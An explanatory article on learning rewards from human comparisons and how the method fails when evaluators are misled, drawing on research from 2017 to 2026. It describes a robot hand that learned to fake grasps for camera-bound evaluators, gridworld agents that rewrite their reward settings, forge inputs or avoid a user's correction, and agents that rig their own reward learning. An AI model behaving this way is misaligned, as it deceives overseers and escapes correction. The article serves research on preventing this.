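# Learning reward from human evaluations of trajectories, and how it fails when the humans are misled

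## What it means to learn a reward from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it tends to score higher. In a board game the score is easy to supply because the rules settle who won. Scoring is harder for most things people want done, so researchers often have the training system learn the scoring rule from people. Evaluators compare two of the program's attempts and say which they prefer, and a second program learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions then serve as the score. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. A built-in weakness of RLHF is that evaluators can only judge what they believe happened.

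### An agent and its score

Suppose a robot, the *agent*, has the job of tidying a child's bedroom. At any moment the room is in some *state* (three toys on the floor, a lamp on the desk) and the robot takes an *action*, such as closing its gripper. It chooses actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in each state and is usually computed by a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the job. The same policy can produce many different trajectories, because it may choose actions at random and because the same action in the same state can have different results.

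*Reward* is the number that scores a single step. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each toy that goes into the toy box and loses 2 for breaking the lamp. The *return* of a trajectory adds up its rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a toy boxed ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return instead of 1. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$, so every toy counts in full. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

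### Two places a reward can come from

Some rewards can be computed automatically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that learns to switch a heater on and off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A thermometer and a line of code can compute this reward without anyone watching. A video game's score can also serve as an automatic reward, as can the output of a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. We call these sensor-based rewards.

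The tidiness of a bedroom is hard to measure with an instrument. A camera that counts objects on the floor would give the same score whether the toys were in their box or kicked under the bed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the similar example of a robot that has to clean a table. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often lead to behaviour that scores well but leaves people dissatisfied.

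The alternative is to have people judge the agent's behaviour. They can't score every step, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Designers therefore collect a modest number of human judgements and fit a *reward model* to them. This is a function that takes in behaviour and outputs a number, and it scores the behaviour that people haven't judged.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, describes this as separating what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it. The person only judges the outcome, and the learning algorithm works out which of the robot's thousand small movements led to a tidy room. The proposal assumes that a model can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge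 exceptions to the second assumption. A yes-or-no answer alone can be as hard to check as to work out, but they think adding an explanation makes evaluation the easier task again, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

That second assumption is important. It is plausible when the evaluator can walk into the bedroom, but less so when she sees it only in a photograph the robot took.

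### The training loop

RLHF repeats four steps:

1. The robot tidies the room many times under its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system shows a person two recordings. She answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the answers collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the model predicts. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the process returns to step 1.

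Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with a version in which the steps ran at the same time and the recordings were clips one or two seconds long. They asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them out of ten because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and the answers were just as useful for learning. Someone who would struggle to say whether a bedroom deserves a 6 or a 7 can often say which of two bedrooms is tidier. An answer of "equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system dropped pairs that the person couldn't compare.

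Collecting comparisons repeatedly matters because, at any point, the reward model has learned only from the behaviour the policy has produced so far. As the policy changes, it reaches situations where the model's predictions are unreliable, and an algorithm that searches for high predicted reward will find the ones where the predictions are too high. New comparisons give people a chance to correct these errors, at least where they can see what is wrong.

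The loop is simpler for language models, as Lambert explains. The state is a user's prompt, the action is the model's entire reply, and the reward model gives the reply a single score. Training also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the learned reward only approximates what people want and a policy that optimizes it too hard goes wrong. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train the same models on programmed rewards in areas such as mathematics, where software can check the answer.

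### From choices to numbers

Step 3 needs a way to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. Applied to trajectories, the rule gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as the logistic function of the difference in their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

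Suppose that in trajectory $A$ the robot boxes three toys and breaks nothing, for a return of 3. In $B$ it boxes three toys and breaks the lamp, for a return of 1. The difference is 2, and $1/(1 + e^{-2})$ is about 0.88, so a person who follows the rule prefers $A$ to $B$ about 88% of the time. In $C$ the robot boxes two toys, leaves one on the floor and breaks nothing, for a return of 2, so the person prefers $A$ to $C$ about 73% of the time. If two trajectories have equal returns, the person picks each half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

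Fitting applies the rule in reverse, using people's choices to estimate the unknown returns. Suppose the reward model currently gives $A$ a total of 1 and $B$ a total of 1.5. It then predicts that people choose $A$ 38% of the time. When a person does choose $A$, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, here 0.97. If the model's scores put $A$ ahead by 2, the loss would be 0.13. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice.

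People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the two options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap in returns.

### What unlimited comparisons recover

In the ideal case, an unlimited supply of comparisons would reveal nearly everything about the true reward that matters for choosing a policy. If the evaluator sees everything that happened and chooses by the logistic rule, her choice probabilities determine the return of every possible trajectory up to a single additive constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this result, which it takes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

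Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so 88% means a difference of 2 and 73% a difference of 1. These differences fix the returns relative to one another, but not their overall level. Returns of 3, 2 and 1 for $A$, $C$ and $B$ produce the same choice probabilities as returns of 103, 102 and 101.

The missing constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. For example, a hasty policy that yields $A$ four times in five and $B$ otherwise has an expected return of 2.6, while a careful policy that always yields $C$ has an expected return of 2. Adding 100 to every trajectory's return raises these to 102.6 and 102, so the hasty policy is still better by 0.6.

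Individual rewards can be ambiguous even when the returns are known. One rule might give a point when the robot puts a toy in the box. Another might give half a point for lifting the toy and half for putting it in the box, and subtract the first half if the robot drops it. As long as the robot starts and finishes with an empty gripper, every complete attempt earns the same return under both rules, so comparing complete attempts can't distinguish them. Comparing fragments can distinguish them, and Skalse and colleagues prove that if people also compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, including single steps and empty clips, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur.

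These results depend on the exact pattern of the evaluator's mistakes as well as on plenty of data. A flawless evaluator would reveal less, because always picking the better trajectory reveals the order $A$, $C$, $B$ but not the gaps between their returns. The returns could then be 3, 2.9 and 1, in which case the careful policy beats the hasty one by 2.9 to 2.6. People's choices carry information about the size of these gaps because people confuse close alternatives more often than distant ones. Lang and colleagues say outright that the rule they assume for these mistakes is false in practice. They keep it as an optimistic assumption and expect real difficulties to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

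The theorem depends just as much on full observation. The formula uses the returns of what actually happened, and an evaluator can base her choices on those returns only if she sees what happened. Suppose the robot kicks all three toys under the bed, for a true return of 0, and shows her a photograph of the clear floor. She thinks the toys are in the box and credits the attempt with a return of 3. When she compares it with $C$, whose photograph shows the one leftover toy, she prefers the kicked toys 73% of the time. The reward model learns that kicking is worth 1 more than $C$, when it is actually worth 2 less. More comparisons from the same kind of photograph would only make the model's estimate of this wrong difference more precise.

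### Judging before and after the results

An evaluator's beliefs also depend on when she is asked. Suppose the robot puts a glass vase on top of the bookcase. She can judge this at once, by how she expects it to turn out (*foresight* evaluation), or a week later, by whether the vase is still in one piece (*hindsight* evaluation).

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the two formally for AI systems that advise people. A person talks to the system, then acts, and her utility is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Write $EU(s, z)$ for the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the conversation has left the person in state of mind $z$. The foresight value averages this over what she believes about the world:

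$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is her belief, which depends on $z$, and $z$ is partly formed by what the system tells her. An adviser can therefore raise the foresight value by making her more hopeful, without changing the world. For the hindsight value, Liang and colleagues keep the same expression but draw $s$ from a separate model of the world, which can be shielded from the adviser's output. Her state of mind still affects what she does next, but it no longer affects the estimate of the outcome that follows.

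Waiting for results helps only if she sees the real results. The photograph of the bedroom floor would look just as good a week later, even though the toys would still be under the bed.

Three questions apply to any agent trained on human judgements. The first is how its reward compares with a sensor's when the agent can tamper, that is, change the process that produces the score instead of doing the task. A robot can cover a camera lens, and it can also arrange the scene that a person will look at. The second is why evaluators need hindsight and what goes wrong without it. The third is whether the learned reward can reflect the fact that evaluators were misled. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists the misleading of evaluators among the method's fundamental problems, meaning those that no version of RLHF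 can fully overcome. The third question is still worth asking because the reward model may have information that the evaluator lacked. In the bedroom example, the model may receive the robot's complete trajectory, including the kicks, while the person who supplies the labels has seen only the photograph. The model's input is then enough to distinguish boxed toys from hidden ones, but the person labels both the same way.

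## Robots and game players trained on human comparisons of video clips

In a June 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought this training loop to modern neural networks. They tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a programmed reward, such as a running robot's speed or the points in a game. The agent never received that reward while it learned from comparisons. The researchers used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done, so they could compare human judgement with a programmed score.

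The researchers had to hide the goal from the agent in other ways too. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because the agent could infer that falling matters if episodes stopped when the robot fell over. Finally, they dropped the penalty for large torques (heavy use of the motors) from the programmed robotics rewards, because people can't see torque in a video and so couldn't have taught the penalty through comparisons.

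### What the evaluators did

The evaluators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Then they compared pairs of clips, each about 1.5 seconds long for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. Each comparison took them three to five seconds.

The evaluators were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only by events they saw, which is hindsight evaluation on a very small scale. In Pong, for example, a clip in which the ball gets past the opponent is good, regardless of how the agent got into that position.

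The clip length was a compromise. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

The reward model was an *ensemble* of three neural networks. Each network trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the system averaged their rescaled outputs. Where the networks disagreed, the comparisons so far were presumably not enough to determine the answer, so the system used disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show people next. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see, had each network predict which clip people would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the networks gave the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the system would choose that pair over one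 where all three gave it a 70% chance.

Ensemble-based selection made performance worse on some tasks. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original paper, found that it did no better than choosing pairs at random, and they went back to random choice.

Each robot task needed 700 human comparisons, and each game needed 5,500. The comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did in training and took a person between 30 minutes and five hours.

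### Programmed score against human judgement

Christiano and colleagues compared three sources of reward. Some agents received the programmed reward at every step. Others learned from synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picked the clip that had earned more programmed reward. The rest learned from comparisons made by people. Any loss in performance from switching to synthetic comparisons comes from inferring the reward from a few thousand choices, and any further loss with human comparisons comes from how people judge.

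On the robotics tasks, neither loss was large. Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the programmed reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the programmed reward, even though the comparisons contain only a fraction of the same information. The researchers suggest that the learned reward assigned value to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent got useful guidance earlier. In the published version of the paper, they add that the scaling of the rewards or a setting of the learning algorithm may also have made the difference.

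One robot, Ant, learned clearly better from people's comparisons than from the synthetic program's. The instructions explain part of this advantage because they asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

The games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert the agent got near that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it never did, though it improved a good deal. Human comparisons did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 of them often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours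 that concentrated the labels in narrow stretches of play.

The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's score. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent moving at random hardly ever does, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The evaluators, however, tended to favour any clip in which the car was making progress towards passing another.

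These comparisons call for some caution because each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, and because one author did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks.

The habit that helped in Enduro did harm in other games. Ibarz and colleagues gave contractors the same instructions and found human comparisons better than synthetic ones in only one of nine games, BeamRider, and clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, the evaluator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, the evaluator marked down clips in which the character died, though the game itself doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive. Plain mistakes made up 5 to 10% of answers, but they did much damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

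All of these games had a score that human judgement replaced, but the method is meant for tasks without one. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour with 900 comparisons, judging the clips themselves. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand and considered the result "a lot less elegant".

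### What happened when the comparisons stopped early

Christiano and colleagues also ran *ablations*, removing parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one, they gathered all the comparisons at the start and gave the reward model no new ones while the agent trained.

In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins very few, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and little that winning one is good.

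The labels in this test were synthetic, so they all agreed with the game's score. The agent still went wrong because the comparisons covered only an early policy's behavior. The full method keeps collecting comparisons during training to prevent this. With that method, the evaluator would soon have compared a clip of an endless volley with a clip of a winning shot and picked the winning shot.

This remedy depends on an evaluator who can see what is wrong with the clip.

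### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Evaluators judged it from two-dimensional video, in which they couldn't tell a real grasp from a hand placed between the camera and the object. The robot learned to place its hand there instead of grasping.

Training could arrive at this because a flat image doesn't record how far away things are, so a hand around an object and a hand hovering in front of it can look nearly the same. An evaluator comparing a clip of the hovering hand with one in which the hand is nowhere near the object would reasonably prefer the hovering hand. The reward model then learns to score that position highly, and the learning algorithm trains the policy to reach it. Hovering is also presumably much easier to learn than grasping, which takes contact and coordinated fingers. Once the policy hovers reliably,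 a true grasp would earn little or no extra reward, because it would look no better on screen.

The robot could learn this without any concept of an audience, because the algorithm only had to strengthen movements that scored well. This was *manipulation*, in the sense that evaluators gave higher ratings because of what they came to believe, not because the outcome had improved. It wasn't tampering, because the robot didn't interfere with the camera or the reward code.

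Unlike in Pong, more comparisons wouldn't have helped, because every new clip came from the same viewpoint. The "can't tell" key that the contractors had in the main experiments wouldn't have helped much either, because people press it when they notice that they lack information, and these clips looked like successes. A programmed reward might well have done better. If the robot was simulated, a line of code could have checked whether the object moved with the hand, and hovering would have earned no reward.

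OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth, and said this dealt with "this particular problem". But the reward still depended on how the scene looked to the evaluators. It could remain just as hard for them to see whether the grip was firm, or whether the object would slip just after the clip ended. Someone also had to discover the false grasp before the lines could be added, and the evaluators' answers would not have revealed it.

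### A learned reward may not train a second agent

After training a successful agent, developers might want to reuse its reward model to train another, perhaps with a better algorithm. This seems easier than training the first agent, since the reward model is already fully trained. Ibarz and colleagues tried it on their nine Atari games by freezing the reward model from a successful run and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

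The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the new agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen models. When evaluators kept comparing clips, they could mark down the bad behaviour as soon as it became common.

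McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a *relearning failure* and look for its causes. In one experiment they trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, always using 2,000 synthetic comparisons, and varied the first agent's total practice from one million to eight million steps. With more practice, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on its reward model performed worse.

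Their explanation is that a well-practised agent mostly runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between two good runs. The reward model then learns little about how to get from flailing, where a new agent starts, to running. The Pong ablation had the opposite problem, because the comparisons came only from a beginner and the model learned too little about good play.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent seldom left it, so hardly any comparisons involved the outer room, and a single neural network could arbitrarily assign high rewards there. Some new agents did better than the first, but almost as many did far worse, and some of those earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five networks, averaging reduced these arbitrary rewards, and every new agent did at least as well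 as the one before it.

It isn't clear how widely these explanations apply. McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks and synthetic labels, and the effect of extra practice didn't appear in a smaller grid. They also say that the Atari failures may have a different cause. But their results suggest that an agent's good behaviour shows only that its reward model was good enough to guide that agent along the path it happened to take. The model may still be wrong about most other behaviour.

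### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on automatically verifiable answers as the method of choice for reasoning in language models. It also notes a more recent move to scoring against written rubrics, which reintroduces preferences and style. Developers still fit reward models to human choices where answers can't be checked automatically. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, does so for plans to repair harm done by an agent operating a computer.

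In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show people videos of two complete attempts at a task and let them say which was better in speed, safety, carefulness, or any other quality they name. A single overall verdict is hard to give when one attempt is faster and the other safer. Across four tasks on real robots and two in simulation, this method outperformed both simple success labels and overall preferences by 38 percentage points.

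Another approach trains one general reward model to judge many tasks from video and a written instruction. These models start from large pretrained networks and learn from a mixture of success labels, progress estimates and preferences, only some of which come from people. *CriticHack* (2026) tests one of them, Robometer, by using it to train a robot to open a drawer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. The same training with the simulator's own completion signal as the reward raised only the success rate. Most failed attempts get nowhere and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so training on Robometer's scores replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. The same effect appeared on a physical robot.

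The robot hand's problem also persists with these automated judges. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on videos of real robots and found that hiding the decisive view made nearly all of them worse at telling progress from setbacks. None could indicate when the video gave too little evidence to judge. When the video showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped the judges built to take each camera as a separate input. All five of these that were tested with three cameras did better with a poor main view plus the other two views than with a good main view alone.

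## The same tampering scored by a sensor and by a person

When an agent tampers with the process that produces its score, a person often has an advantage over a program. She can notice that a robot has thrown a cloth over a camera, whereas a program that counts the toys in the camera's picture counts none. But she has this advantage only while she can see the tampering. The robot hand fooled the people who judged it, and a line of code might well have caught the deception.

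### Where an agent can interfere

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines the possibilities in a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the board by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area.

In one version of the board, the agent can reach its own reward function. Two squares hold the settings $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$, each either +1 or −1, and the reward at each step is

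$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Standing on one of these squares flips its setting. At the start, the settings are wrong and favour rocks. The board also has a user, and visiting the user's square changes both settings to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

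Everitt and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*. The term covers both rewriting the reward code, as the agent does by flipping the settings, and interfering with the feedback that trains the reward function, as it does if it walks around the user to avoid a correction. The second kind, *feedback tampering*, is the more relevant danger for a reward model, which learns the task only from people's answers.

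*Input tampering* changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. In another version of the board, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, which covers four squares. A special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

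Under this definition, input tampering depends on how the picture relates to the facts relevant to the task. Holding a photograph in front of a lens therefore counts, even though the camera accurately shows what is in front of it. The hovering robot hand comes close to this, because the camera worked normally but an image that would usually have meant "grasped" no longer did.

### Designs that remove the incentive

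Everitt and colleagues don't expect locking or encrypting the reward process to stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with it, so they look for designs under which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

*Current-reward-function optimization* protects the reward function by having the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent adds up $R(S_t; \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at a future time $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that time. The redesigned agent, planning at time $k$, adds up $R(S_t; \theta_k)$ instead. Suppose rocks are currently worth −1, and a plan would change that value to +1 and then bring in two rocks. The ordinary agent expects +2 from the plan, while the redesigned agent expects −2 and rejects it.

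But the current settings may be wrong, as they are at the start of the example. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and go on gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if its present settings would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and in the example it eventually gathers diamonds as intended. However, because this agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it won't protect the function from accidental ones. The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the settings, the agent might gain by changing them to convince those readers that it will cooperate.

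Feedback needs a different treatment, because the agent should learn from it. The agent could maximize what the user intends and treat the user's answers as evidence of that intention. Forging an answer is then pointless, since a forged answer carries no information about the intention. However, the designer has to specify in advance how answers relate to intentions, including the answers of someone the agent has influenced. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intention. If the specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. Even if the specification is correct, the agent has an incentive to get more information and might forcefully interrogate the user.

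The agent could instead maximize the reward function the user would have given it if the agent had followed a harmless default policy, such as going to the user and staying there. This avoids specifying how answers relate to intentions, but the agent must accurately predict what would have happened.

To detect input tampering, a reward function could use the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which would include any visit to the square that produces fake diamonds. On the example board, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly.

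A more practical reward function might use the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world instead of the picture. Adding a fifth fake diamond clears the view and makes the real squares reappear, so the agent must keep track of the real diamonds to predict its future observations well. This works only if the reward function interprets the internal estimate correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress.

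Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work. Their designs also don't help anyone write a reward function that describes the task correctly.

### One trick, three scores

The bedroom robot's score depends on whether a sensor or a person judges it. Suppose the robot has to put three toys in the toy box. The sensor is a scale under the box, and a program converts the weight into a number of toys. The person watches a recording from a fixed camera that shows the box and most of the floor. Each toy in the box earns 1 point, and the person subtracts 2 points if she finds that the robot faked the result. The scores below are illustrative, not experimental data.

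| What the robot did | Sensor | Person judging at once | Person who later learns the truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Honest success:** put all three toys in the box | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Honest failure:** put one toy in the box and left two on the floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Visible tampering:** put books of the right weight in the box in full view and left the toys on the floor | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| **Hidden tampering:** filled the box with books behind its back and pushed the toys under the bed, out of shot | 3 | 3 | −2 |

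When the robot doesn't tamper, the person's scores add nothing to the scale's readings, and she costs more and gets tired. Her scores matter when the robot puts books in the box while she watches. The scale gives the same reading as it would for success, but she scores the tampering below a failure without tampering. The result doesn't depend on the penalty, because without it she would give 0, which is still less than 1.

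When the robot hides the trick, she makes the same error as the scale, just as she did with the photograph of the clear floor. Human judgement therefore penalizes tampering only to the extent that people notice it. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time and otherwise earn 1, for an average of 2. If an attempt at tampering goes unnoticed with probability $p$, its average score from the person judging at once is

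$$3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$$

When the person does the scoring, tampering scores higher on average than honest work, which gets a 2, only if the robot can hide it more than 80% of the time ($p > 0.8$). The scale gives every tampering attempt a 3, so tampering always scores higher than honest work. Now suppose the person later discovers a quarter of the tricks that fooled her at first, and corrects those scores before training uses them. Even if the robot hid every attempt at first, only 75% would stay hidden, and tampering would score lower on average than honest work.

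A person can also mistake honest work for a trick, an error not shown in the table. If the robot actually fills the box but has its back to the camera, she may suspect it of hiding something and give it a lower score.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

These scores assume that the evaluator's standards are fixed. In practice, people may keep giving feedback while the agent acts, so its behaviour can affect which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it and knows how its actions affect what it will learn.

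In their example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and she adopts the career recommended by the first parent she asks. Success is easier in banking, so she can earn a reward of 10 if the banker's reward function is the right one, and a reward of 1 if the doctor's is.

Suppose she knows that her parents agree, but not which career they favour. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled before she asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the probability of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ must have the form

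$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments, here the possible answers of the two parents. Her actions can change what she knows about the environment, which is the second factor. They can't change which reward function is right in a given environment, which is the first.

Suppose she knows that her mother would say banker and her father would say doctor. Her choice of whom to ask then decides her career. This process is *riggable*, meaning that the reward function she should expect to end up with depends on her own policy. She would ask her mother even if that lost her 1 point whichever career was right, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Yet asking her mother is worse under either reward function, since it lowers the banker's score from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0. Armstrong and colleagues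 prove that agents with an unriggable process never make one form of this sacrifice.

An unriggable process can still go wrong if the agent can influence it. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win remains one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

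Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a gridworld version of the career problem, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Its reward function therefore remained an equal mix of banker and doctor, and it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which it would have learned had it asked.

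The proposed remedy uses the same kind of counterfactual as the default policy in the gridworld of rocks and diamonds. Suppose an agent must maximize whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope within the next hour. The agent can write the note itself. But if it must maximize the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, a note it writes itself contains no information about its goal.

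The drawback is that people must define the learning process precisely in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the lesson of the Pong experiment, because the new comparisons that keep a reward model accurate during training can also give the agent a way to influence the model.

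### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that keeps asking for feedback during training but removes one incentive to corrupt it. A person scores how much she approves of an action in the current state, taking its later consequences into account. The agent learns to take the action with the highest immediate approval and doesn't add up future scores ($\gamma = 0$), so it gains nothing from creating opportunities to tamper later.

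The agent could still gain from tampering now if a tampering action raises the score that action receives. To prevent this, the policy draws two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, and the person scores the other.

Suppose an agent can either work, which a person scores 1, or press a button, which she scores 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. At first the agent chooses each action half the time. If the person scores the action the agent takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so training favours the button. With *decoupled approval*, she scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so the button is equally likely to inflate the score for either action. Scores for working then average 6, halfway between 1 and 11, and scores for pressing average 5, halfway between 0 and 10, so working leads by 1,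 as it did in the person's original scores.

The general argument is short. Write $\pi(k \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the scored action $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ for the amount that tampering adds to the feedback. In a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters in proportion to the feedback, the average effect of the tampering is

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = 0$$

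The expectation is a product of two factors because the policy draws the two actions independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others.

This proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. Putting the evaluator in a generous mood might do that, but persuading her that one action is good would not. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to her score for pressing it and nothing to her score for working. Working then averages 1 and pressing averages 5, so training favours pressing despite the decoupling. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption.

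The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the value of the feedback, so an agent can change its score by pushing the blocks. The results below are for agents trained with versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. An episode counts as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differ by more than 10.

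| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

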